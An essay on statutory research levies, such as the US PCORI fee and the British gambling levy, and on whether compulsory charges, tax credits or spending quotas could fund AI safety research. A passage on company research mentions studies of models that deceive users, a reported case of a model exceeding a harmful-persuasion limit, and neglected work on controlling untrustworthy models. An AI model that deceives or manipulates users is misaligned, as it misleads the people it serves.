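# Statutory research levies on industry as a way to fund AI safety research

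## What a statutory research levy is

A statutory research levy is a charge that a law imposes on the firms in an industry and reserves, wholly or partly, for research. Governments have used such levies to fund studies of gambling harm, comparisons of medical treatments, crop and livestock science, and natural gas technology. A government could draw on any of these examples to make AI developers pay for safety research.

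Suppose a US employer runs a self-insured health plan, meaning it pays its staff's medical bills itself instead of buying insurance, and the plan covers an average of 1,000 people over the year, including dependants. The IRS guidance page *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee (IRC 4375, 4376, and 4377)* lists a rate of $3.84 per person for plan years ending between October 2025 and September 2026, so the employer owes $3,840. If the plan year ended on 31 December 2025, the money was due by 31 July 2026, as the accounting firm EY explains in *New amount for PCORI fee calculation increases to $3.84 per covered life* (2025).

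The payment goes towards a trust fund whose main recipient is the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit corporation that Congress authorised in 2010. PCORI pays universities and hospitals to find out which of two or more treatments works better. GAO's *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the example of a study comparing aspirin with heparin, an injectable blood thinner, for preventing clots after a fracture. Patients on aspirin did about as well and kept to their treatment better. Our employer gets no licence or inspection in return for its $3,840. Like every other employer in the country, it may gain a little if doctors learn that a cheap drug works well enough.

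### Levies, taxes and fees

A statutory research levy is a compulsory payment that the law ties to a purpose connected with the industry that pays it. A tax is also compulsory, but a government can usually spend the proceeds on whatever it likes. A user fee, unlike a tax, buys something specific for the person who pays it, such as a passport.

A levy's legal name is a poor guide to how it works. Congress called the PCORI charge a "fee", yet employers report it on an excise tax return. British gambling operators pay a "levy", American farmers pay a "checkoff", and gas pipelines collected a "surcharge". Whether a charge is a tax or a fee can decide a court case, but it reveals little about how the money is collected and spent.

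Tying money to a purpose is called earmarking, or hypothecation in British writing. Earmarks vary in strength. The PCORI money sits in a dedicated Treasury account, but according to PolicyRisk, a website with an annotated copy of the tax code, spending from the fund ends on 30 September 2029 and any balance then goes to the government's general account. The same provision defines the fee's net revenue as what the Treasury collects minus the income tax it loses because of the fee, so the amount counted for the fund is somewhat smaller than what employers pay.

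An earmark can also cover several purposes at once. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* guidance, published in December 2025, reports that the levy had raised just under £120 million that year. Research gets 20% of this, a little under £24 million, while prevention of gambling harm gets 30% and treatment gets 50%.

A firm owes the base multiplied by the rate. The base is the quantity being charged for (such as insured people, revenue or gas volume), and the rate is the charge per unit. For most British gambling operators, the base is the previous year's gross gambling yield, roughly the stakes they took minus the winnings they paid out, and the rate runs from 0.1% to 1.1% depending on the type of business. An online operator with a yield of £50 million owes £550,000, of which £110,000 goes to research. A land-based casino with the same yield owes £250,000.

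The choice of base determines who pays more. A charge per head is the same for a generous health plan as for a basic one, and a charge on revenue applies even to a fast-growing firm that is losing money. Exemptions also affect who pays. Medicare and Medicaid, the big US public health programmes, are exempt from the PCORI fee, and the National Lottery is exempt from the gambling levy.

The levy payer is the firm or person legally required to pay, but someone else may bear the cost. Under the original gas surcharge, pipelines added the charge to their regulated prices and passed the money on, so in practice the levy fell on people who burned gas. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), a proposed rule from the federal regulator of interstate pipelines, describes the pipelines as conduits between their customers and the research body.

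A levy operates at arm's length if those who pay it do not choose the researchers, the questions or what the researchers publish. Each of these is worth checking separately, because a firm with no say over which university gets a grant may still sit on the committee that lists the research topics, and choosing the topics could be more useful to the firm than choosing the university.

Three other kinds of payment look similar from the outside:

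- **An inspection fee** covers the cost of supervising the firms that pay it. If a developer pays a government laboratory to test its new model before release, that is a user fee, even if the testers learn something of general interest. Some regulators divide their whole running costs among the firms they oversee in proportion to a measure such as size (a pro rata assessment). That still pays for supervision unless the law also sets some of it aside for research.
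- **A fine** punishes a firm for breaking a rule. Levy payers have done nothing wrong. Fines are also an awkward way to pay for five-year studies, since the income dries up if everybody behaves.
- **A gift** can stop whenever the donor likes, and the donor can pick who receives it. A company's pledge to spend money on safety research belongs here, however sincere the pledge, unless some law or contract makes it binding.

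### Four levies compared

The table sets out the four main cases as they stand in 2026, or as they stood when they ended.

| Industry | Who pays | Base | Who spends the research money | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling (Great Britain) | Licensed operators | Mostly the previous year's gross gambling yield | UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission, the regulator | Yes, since April 2025 |
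| Health insurance (US) | Insurers, and employers with self-insured plans | Average number of people covered | Mainly PCORI | Yes, for plan years ending before 1 October 2029 |
| Farming (Australia and US) | Growers and livestock producers | Quantity or value of what they sell | Research corporations in Australia, commodity boards in the US | Yes |
| Natural gas (US) | Interstate pipelines, which charged their customers | Volume of gas carried | Gas Research Institute, a nonprofit | No, ended by 31 December 2004 |

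The gas surcharge fits the definition least well, because no statute required pipelines to pay for research. They joined the Gas Research Institute as members, and the regulator, FERC, approved a charge on the gas they carried. Pipelines could resign, and FERC records that two did. The surcharge still belongs in the comparison because customers had little choice about paying and it is the only one of the four cases that has ended. FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) rejected a new surcharge proposed by the institute's successor, citing a settlement under which funding was to be purely voluntary after 2004.

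In each of these cases, the money goes to a body that plans a research programme and pays universities, hospitals or laboratories to carry it out, so neither the tax collector nor the regulator does most of the research. These bodies differ a lot in how closely they are tied to the levy payers. UK Research and Innovation is a public agency with no gambling operators among its members, whereas the Gas Research Institute's members were pipeline companies and gas utilities.

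The levies also differ in size. GAO counts $2.7 billion in PCORI award commitments over fiscal years 2019 to 2024, including $675 million in 2024, which is many times the research share of the gambling levy.

### Who pays for AI safety research in 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. New York law sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model.

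AI safety research is work to find out how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test what models can do, such as whether they can help someone break into a computer network. Others study interpretability (working out what is going on inside a model) or control (limiting the damage a model could do if it misbehaved). The field's boundaries are unclear. For example, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a programme on "AI resilience" that includes defences against biological threats and work on AI's effects on young people. A statute creating a levy would have to specify whether such work counts as safety research.

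Most of the AI safety spending that outsiders can count comes from philanthropy, and more than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

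For the rest of the field, Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, maintains the fullest list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which covers 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $1.85 billion in expected giving for 2026, compared with about $570 million in 2025. I would not rely heavily on either total.

Many entries are Manifund's best guesses, and money that one funder passes to another can appear twice. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, well above Coefficient's own figure, because it adds up two grant funds with a wider scope.

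The funders also overlap in the organisations they support. FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. All three are on Manifund's list, and Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. If he and Tuna changed their minds about AI, it would affect much of the field within a year or two.

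The developers pay for safety research in their own laboratories, possibly spending more than any philanthropist, but they don't publish regular, comparable accounts of it. Their support for outsiders is easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Manifund found no new grantees from the fund in 2026 and thinks it is winding down. The OpenAI Foundation could provide much more, an estimated $250 million for 2026, but by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time worth $250 million over five years, an average of $50 million a year, to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

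Governments run testing institutes and make grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. In the US, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

A levy on frontier developers would add to existing funding. Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026 is larger than PCORI's awards in fiscal 2024. The case for a levy would therefore have to rest on something other than a lack of money, such as how long the present funding will last, how few people control it, or whether researchers can risk annoying the companies that help to pay them.

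### The decisions a designer faces

The first decision is whether to make payment compulsory. If payment is voluntary, firms may free-ride, benefiting from research that others paid for, but compulsion also has drawbacks. The levy's designer then needs to know what developers already pay, or have promised to pay, to avoid charging them twice for the same thing.

If a levy still looks worthwhile, policymakers have to decide what to charge it on, at what rates, and how to divide the proceeds between research and other uses. The British gambling levy is the most recent example. They also have to choose who spends the money. This could be an independent institute, as in US health research; a body in which the payers vote, as in farming; or an industry institute whose budget a regulator approves, as in gas. Under any of these arrangements, the government could add matching funds tied to the amount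 the levy raises.

The levy's legal form has to survive a court challenge from firms that don't want to pay. The levy then has to stay in force, which is harder if it has a sunset, a date on which it ends unless the legislature renews it. After some years the legislature will want to know whether the research was worth the money. That depends partly on additionality, which is how much the levy added to research spending rather than replacing what firms, donors or governments would have spent anyway.

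For AI, policymakers also have to decide how much to trust this experience, since a handful of fast-growing developers are not much like thousands of wheat farmers. It makes sense to put numbers on a base, a rate and a budget only after that.

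## Deciding whether to compel payment

Imagine five firms that sell similar products, and a research project that would cost $100 million. The results would be public, and each firm would gain $40 million from them, perhaps through fewer accidents. The project is worth doing, since the firms would gain $200 million between them. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, and every firm does best if the others pay. If the law charges each of them $20 million, the project goes ahead and every firm ends up $20 million better off.

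The free-rider argument for a levy is weaker when only a few firms would benefit from the research. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each of five firms. Three of them could split the bill, pay about $33.3 million each and still come out about $6.7 million ahead. If the project collapses unless all three pay, none of the three gains by dropping out. The deal could still fail if the three resent the other two firms getting $40 million each for nothing. With fifty firms gaining $4 million each, at least 26 would have to sign for each of them to come out ahead.

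Most research programmes can shrink without collapsing, though, which makes free-riding more tempting. Suppose each dollar of research is worth 40 cents to each of the five firms, however much they spend in total. A firm that withdraws its $20 million loses only $8 million of benefit, so it gains by withdrawing, whatever the others do. Even a small club will then break up unless a contract or law obliges its members to pay what they promised.

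Now suppose that each firm would gain only $10 million from the project, while people outside the industry would gain $300 million. Five chief executives who trusted each other completely would still turn it down, because their firms would pay $100 million to gain $50 million. A compulsory charge of $20 million per firm would leave each firm $10 million worse off, although society would gain a net $250 million.

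AI safety research probably includes many projects like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent. The harm falls on the victims, so the developer has less reason to pay for research into preventing it.

The arithmetic shows that somebody should pay for such research. Concluding that the firms should pay also requires the judgement that companies ought to bear the cost of studying the risks their products create.

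### Research that companies neglect

AI developers already do plenty of safety research without a levy. A chatbot that insults customers loses business, so its maker has good reason to train it better. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more useful. A levy spent on more work of this kind would mostly fund research that companies would have paid for anyway.

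*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Safety training by the supplier helps all the agencies, but the supplier captures only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates with each of them. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry. The competing agencies, however, tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so it supports a levy only for more ordinary failures.

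Companies have less reason to fund results that help their rivals as much as themselves, and less still to fund results that embarrass them. A study of whether a company's model deceives its users could lead to bad publicity and an expensive delay. Iskandar Haykel of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that OpenAI reportedly rushed its safety tests in 2024 to launch GPT-4o, and that an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own limit for harmful persuasion.

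Companies' publications give some idea of which research they avoid. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one was about "model organisms", simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behaviour on which researchers can test remedies. Two were about designing systems to be safe from the start, for example with formal proofs, and none was about risks from interactions between AI systems.

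Delaney and colleagues also asked whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product would give companies a reason to do each kind of work. They expected these three topics to stay neglected without outside money. They did not expect the same of research on controlling untrustworthy models, although they had found no papers on that either.

Their count stops in July 2024 and misses unpublished work, so legislators should not copy the list into a statute. A levy-funded body could instead ask whether a developer would still pay for each proposal if the results had to be public and might be unfavorable. Some of the neglected work concerns less dramatic risks. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that companies concentrate on alignment and testing before release and give less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

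### How much new research a levy would buy

Suppose a levy raises $100 million for research. The firms respond by cutting $30 million from their own safety budgets, and a donor who had been supporting the same university groups moves $20 million to something else. Total research funding has risen by $50 million, so the levy's additionality is 50%. The firms and the donor still have the other $50 million to use elsewhere, but research funding has grown by only half of what the levy's sponsors will probably claim.

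Firms paying a levy would be unlikely to cut the research that keeps their products working. They would more likely cut work they publish for everybody's benefit, which is most similar to what the levy would fund. A finance director could reasonably argue that the company now pays for such work through the levy. The levy should displace less research if it funds studies that companies were already avoiding.

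Outside research could also make in-house research more productive, and a company might then do more of it. In *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards* (1993), the economist Paul Romer asserts that firms' own research complements research that a whole industry pays for, but he does not measure this. To find out whether a levy on AI developers displaces in-house work or encourages it, a legislature would have to make developers report their safety spending for a year or two before the levy starts.

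A shortage of researchers would also reduce the amount of research a levy adds. If a levy-funded institute hires an interpretability team away from a developer, the team may become more independent, but the total amount of interpretability research hardly increases.

### Letting firms vote for their own levy

Romer's paper was mainly about how to combine compulsion with consent. He thought governments were good at making everybody share a cost but bad at choosing what to buy, and that firms would choose better but would free-ride if they could.

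Under his scheme, firms would petition the US secretary of commerce, who would hold a hearing on whether their plan met a genuine public need. If it did, the whole industry would vote on a tax of up to about 2% on its sales. If enough firms voted in favour (counted by sales, by number of firms or by some mixture), every firm would have to pay, including those that voted against it.

Firms would set up nonprofit boards, and each firm would pay its tax to the boards it chose rather than to the government. In Romer's example, a widget maker with sales of $100 million owes 1% and gives the whole $1 million to a board that funds university research. A competitor with sales of $200 million splits its $2 million between this board and another that develops better machinery. A firm that dislikes both boards can start a third.

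The boards could pay only for things that benefit the entire industry, and could not fund lobbying or research inside a member firm. The firms could vote to abolish the tax at a scheduled election. Romer took much of this from American farm levies, which growers approve by ballot. Those levies send all the money to a single board, but Romer wanted several so that none could become complacent.

The economists who discussed the paper were interested but had doubts. Zvi Griliches was not sure that firms would "tax themselves for the public good". He thought that competition would pass most of the benefits on to customers, so firms might see little reason to vote yes. A small firm might also send its share to a pet project and rely on the big firms to fund the important work.

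Linda Cohen thought compulsory payment might make the scheme more workable than voluntary cooperation, which tends to break down when firms compete. For example, as the electricity business became more competitive, Southern California Edison, a large and innovative utility, left the Electric Power Research Institute because it no longer wanted to share its technology.

The main problem with using Romer's boards to fund safety research is that people outside the industry don't get a vote. In the example where the public would gain $300 million and each firm would lose $10 million, all five firms would vote no. The secretary of commerce could reject a bad petition but would have to wait for the firms to submit a good one. Even if a levy passed, the firms could give all their money to a board that studied accidents costly to themselves rather than one that studied harm to others.

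A legislature could keep the compulsory charge and drop the vote and the choice of boards. But Romer regarded the freedom to leave a bad board as the main protection against waste and political interference, and warned that the scheme would be much riskier without it. A levy meant to protect outsiders therefore needs some other check on the people spending the money, such as review by independent scientists and grants that expire.

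### General taxation and the argument over earmarking

If the public gets most of the benefit, the government could fund the research through general taxation. This would spread the cost over the whole economy and avoid a dispute about which companies count as frontier developers. It would also let a legislature compare AI safety with other spending, and researchers would not have to worry about upsetting industry funders.

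The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI systems and develops standards for them. Many observers think the draft is unlikely to pass, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Even if it did pass, Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

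A government could also tax AI companies and put the proceeds into its general budget. Finance ministries usually prefer this to earmarking, with some reason, because the amount a levy raises may not match the amount of research worth doing. A 0.1% levy on an industry with $50 billion in revenue raises $50 million. If revenue quadruples, the research body gets $200 million, whether or not it has four times as many good projects, and the extra money can't go to a hospital that needs it more.

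An earmark may also add less to research funding than the levy raises. Suppose a government spends $60 million a year on AI safety and cuts this to $10 million when a $100 million levy begins. The research body receives every dollar the law promised, but the government has freed $50 million for other purposes.

The argument for earmarking is that research takes years, while budgets and ministers change more often. A research body with its own income also has less need to please politicians. Romer worried especially about politicians choosing the projects. By his account, Michigan lawmakers put $25 million for flat-panel screens into the 1993 US defence budget and worded the law to suit a Michigan company.

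Earmarking can also make payers more willing. Romer mentions that drug companies had recently backed higher fees for the Food and Drug Administration on the understanding that the agency would hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. For AI, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) similarly argues for funding oversight through a tax on the industry, because it would bring in steady revenue and the authorities already know how to collect and audit taxes.

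A legislature can answer part of the finance ministry's objection by fixing the research budget for several years and adjusting the levy rate to raise that amount. Stopping a later government from cutting its own contribution would be much harder.

### Leaving payment to the companies

A voluntary fund could start without waiting for a legislature. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they calculate as roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could pick its own. The plan covers assessments of AI models rather than safety research in general, but the same arrangement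 could work for research grants.

There are so few frontier developers that a voluntary agreement is plausible. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way for developers to avoid a race to the bottom, and voluntary funding has worked elsewhere. Romer found that American cable television companies serving 85% of the country's cable subscribers were voluntarily paying 2 cents per subscriber per month to a shared laboratory, CableLabs.

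But CableLabs worked on things like digital compression, which its members could use to improve their own service. A fund that published damaging findings about its contributors would be harder to sustain, because any of them could leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum start the new fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund, which now appears to be winding down.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also proposes a way to separate companies from their examiners, but it would require companies to pay. A separate administrator would collect the money, and a public body would approve the administrator's budget and fees.

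### Rewarding research with a tax credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a 25% tax credit for frontier developers that spend more on safety and security research than in the previous year, publish their findings and maintain a public plan for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The developers would choose the projects, which has advantages because they know their own models best and the government wouldn't need a new grantmaking body.

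Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the exemption would save the company $2.1 million, whereas a true credit would save it the full $10 million.

The cost to the government also depends on whether the credit applies to all the research or only to the increase. In Haykel's example, the 25% applies to the whole $40 million. If the developer had spent $39 million the year before, a true credit would cost the government $10 million in revenue in return for $1 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000.

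The bigger limitation is that a 25% credit won't change many decisions about research that mostly benefits others. It would cut the cost of our $100 million project to $75 million, still far more than the $40 million that any one firm would gain. The credit would have to be over 60% to persuade a firm to pay alone.

A tax credit also doesn't immediately help a company much if it owes no tax. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes many frontier developers as startups with enormous losses. Haykel suggests the government could pay loss-making companies the credit in cash or let them sell it. Either would help, but would also give companies even more reason to relabel ordinary product development as safety research. Romer predicted the same problem for research tax credits in general.

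### Requiring companies to spend a set share on safety

A government could instead require each developer to spend a minimum share of its research budget on safety. This could produce far more research than any plausible levy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A developer with a research budget of $9 billion would have to spend at least $3 billion, which is more than PCORI awarded in the six years to 2024. The developer's researchers would also have access to its newest models and enough computing power to study them.

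The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests applying such a rule to computing power. Companies would have to use some percentage of it for safety research, ideally in a transparent way, and another percentage for serving customers. The second percentage matters because companies would have to take the computing power for extra safety research from another use. As Gan explains, taking it from customers gives them less service now. Taking it from research on more capable models delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better products. If the law sets a minimum only for safety, each company can choose which of these to cut.

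Enforcement would be difficult. An inspector can count a company's chips but would find it harder to tell whether an experiment run on them is safety research, and some experiments make a model both safer and more capable. A company could meet its quota by relabeling work it already does as safety research. It could also do useful research but publish only the results that make it look good.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a pledge is not enough to protect safety research. In 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Haykel notes that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. A legal duty would be harder to abandon, but only if the law defined safety research clearly enough for a regulator to notice when a company stopped doing it.

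### When a levy is the better choice

A levy is better than general taxation if the legislature wants the industry to bear the cost and can't credibly promise to fund research for long enough. If a government is prepared to give an independent research funder ten years of secure money, a levy changes little except who pays. A levy also makes little sense if the government plans to cut its own AI safety budget by the amount the levy raises.

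Compelling AI developers to pay is hard to justify if they will sign binding, multi-year funding contracts and let an outside body choose the research. A government could reasonably give them a deadline to do so. It should impose a levy if large companies stay out, contributions are too small, or companies can withdraw when they dislike a finding.

The choice between a levy and a tax credit depends mainly on how much of the benefit a company keeps. If a project would return 80 cents to the company per dollar spent, a 25% credit is enough, and there's no need for a new research body. A levy is better for projects that would return 10 or 40 cents, and for those that no company wants to see published.

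Requiring companies to spend a minimum amount on their own safety research is better than a levy for research that needs the newest models and huge amounts of computing power. Levy money can't buy access to a model that its developer refuses to share, so the law would have to require access separately. A levy is better for independent work, such as checking a developer's claims about its own safety. A government could use both, but it shouldn't let companies count levy payments towards the in-house minimum, or they could cut their own research by a dollar for every dollar they paid.

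## What AI developers are already required or asked to pay

From 1 January 2027, large AI developers that operate in New York will have to pay for the state office that supervises them. The charge funds oversight rather than research, but it applies to the same few companies that a research levy would target. Politicians and AI executives have also proposed much larger payments, mostly to help workers who lose their jobs or to give the public a share of the industry's wealth.

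A developer with AI revenue of $50 billion a year and a market value of $1 trillion might pay New York about $2 million a year. A tax proposed in the House of Representatives would cost it at least $1.5 billion a year, and a Senate bill would give the government half the company, worth about $500 billion.

### New York's charge for oversight

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to cover the state's costs of administering the act. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small AI laboratory owned by a big retailer would qualify because of the retailer's sales.

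The act also requires these companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the scheme. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office's first full-time employee was named in September.

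The department must divide its costs among the developers in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, which could greatly affect how much each developer pays. The Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, in *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* ("New York tightens control over AI"), puts the state budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, to cover computer systems and staff. This figure comes from a single news report, and the department may charge a different amount, but it gives a rough idea of the scale.

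Suppose the department has to recover $10.4 million from three developers whose corporate groups have revenues of $400 billion, $50 billion and $1 billion. If it splits the cost equally, each pays about $3.5 million. If it splits the cost in proportion to group revenue, the largest pays about $9.2 million, the middle one about $1.2 million and the smallest about $23,000. With five developers and equal shares, each would pay about $2.1 million, the figure I used for our example developer.

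Group revenue would be an odd measure for a company such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. Revenue from AI alone would be fairer, but the department would have to decide how much of an advertising sale or office software subscription is payment for AI.

The department already charges cryptocurrency businesses for their supervision, as Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* explains. Part of each firm's charge depends on the value of its transactions and of the assets it holds for customers, because larger and more complex firms take longer to supervise. The department divides its remaining costs equally among the firms.

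If the AI office used a similar formula, it might attribute $6 million of a $10 million budget to supervising particular developers and divide that amount among them by size. Five developers would split the other $4 million equally, paying $800,000 each. The smallest developer would then pay a reasonable share of the fixed costs but less in total than the largest.

The department does not appear to have published a formula for AI developers yet. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, mentions the payments but not how to calculate them. The state has opened the online portal where large developers must register by 1 January.

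A large developer that hasn't paid its share is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The office can also impose a penalty equal to the unpaid amount, so a developer that ignores a $2 million charge could owe $4 million.

The charge can't easily fund research grants, because the act limits it to the costs of administration. The office could probably use it to pay experts to check a developer's safety plan, but a three-year university project on interpretability would be hard to describe as an administrative cost. New York is funding research separately. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new state research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, which will test advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans.

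State legislators are already considering a tougher version of the law. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. That would include well-funded startups with little revenue. If these startups also had to share the office's costs, they would pay almost nothing under a formula based on revenue.

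The new bill would also require annual safety audits by outsiders, and a law in Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. Developers may spend more on auditors than on New York's charge. Audits can reveal problems with particular models, but an auditor checking whether a company followed its safety plan isn't looking for better ways to make AI safe.

### Taxing AI to help workers

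Most of the proposals in Congress would spend the money on workers. One reason is that the US government depends heavily on taxing wages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes. If AI replaces many workers, the government will lose payroll tax revenue just as more people need its help.

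Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, have introduced a bill to tax major AI companies. A company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. The revenue figure would include certain sales to affiliated companies, so a developer couldn't avoid the whole tax by selling through another part of its group.

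Our example developer would owe $1.5 billion on its revenue. It would pay more only if its tokens were worth over $75 billion, one and a half times its revenue. That could happen if it gave away a popular chatbot or used huge numbers of tokens for its own work, depending on how the government valued tokens that nobody had bought.

These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or lower, and they would rise with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care. Raising more during a jobs crisis makes sense for that purpose, but it would be a strange way to fund research, because a laboratory would receive extra money when unemployment rose and might then have to dismiss its new researchers when the economy recovered.

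Other proposals are less precise. Senator Ron Wyden wants to change the tax treatment of AI data centres and create a new excise tax, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy that data centres use. Energy use is easy to measure because electricity companies already meter it, but an efficient developer would pay less than an inefficient one that sold the same service.

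Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which would take contributions from AI companies and invest in workers. He hasn't set a rate or decided whether the contribution would be a tax, so it could be anything from a compulsory levy to a corporate donation. He told Bloomberg Tax that a tax was possible and that he had discussed the options with AI companies.

Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, suggested charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent per token. The effect would depend heavily on the fraction. If a developer sells a million tokens for $10, each token sells for a thousandth of a cent. A tax of a hundredth of a cent per token would be ten times that price, and almost nobody would keep buying. A fixed tax per token would also become a larger share of the price if tokens became cheaper, whereas a tax set as a percentage of revenue would stay in proportion.

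Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that governments can define a token clearly enough to tax it. Companies divide data into tokens in different ways, so two of them could process the same sentence and owe different amounts. The House bill partly avoids this by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number. A research levy on revenue alone would be simpler, though officials would still have to separate AI revenue from a company's other revenue.

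### Taking payment in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require AI companies to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of each company's total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve its existing owners' percentage stakes. Whenever the company issued more shares, for example to reward staff, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number.

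The bill's definition is much broader than Osmonbekov's description of a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so it would also include chipmakers such as Nvidia. The threshold for training computation is a tenth of New York's. Some companies would first have to separate their AI business from the rest of the group, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business.

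The shares would go into a national fund. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on things like health care, education and housing. The listed uses don't include safety research.

The Treasury's half of our example developer would be worth $500 billion, and 5% of that is $25 billion a year. The bill does not allow the fund's payments to force a sale of the shares, so the money would presumably have to come from dividends. The Treasury would receive half of any dividend, so the developer would have to pay out $50 billion a year, which is its entire revenue. The fund would therefore probably pay much less than 5% for many years.

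The bill might also affect safety research through company boards. A seven-member commission, whose goals would include public safety, would vote the government's shares and appoint board representatives. The representatives could pursue the commission's goals even when this reduced profits, so they might persuade a company to spend more on safety research. The company would still control the research, however, and have reasons to hide embarrassing results.

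Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, has also suggested that AI companies pay tax in shares. This would suit an industry with large losses, because a company can hand over shares even when it has little cash. A government could use a much smaller payment of this kind to endow a research institute. A 0.1% stake in our example developer would be worth $1 billion, and spending 5% of that each year would provide $50 million.

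I don't think this would be a good way to fund independent safety research. The institute would own part of the company it was studying, so a finding that lowered the share price would also reduce the institute's budget. The government could avoid the conflict by selling the shares and giving the institute cash, but that might be difficult if the company wasn't listed on a stock market.

### A European levy for culture

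Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, has proposed a levy of 1% to 1.5% of AI companies' European revenue to fund culture. Our example developer would owe between $100 million and $150 million a year. An American company would have to pay the levy on its European sales even if it trained all its models in the United States.

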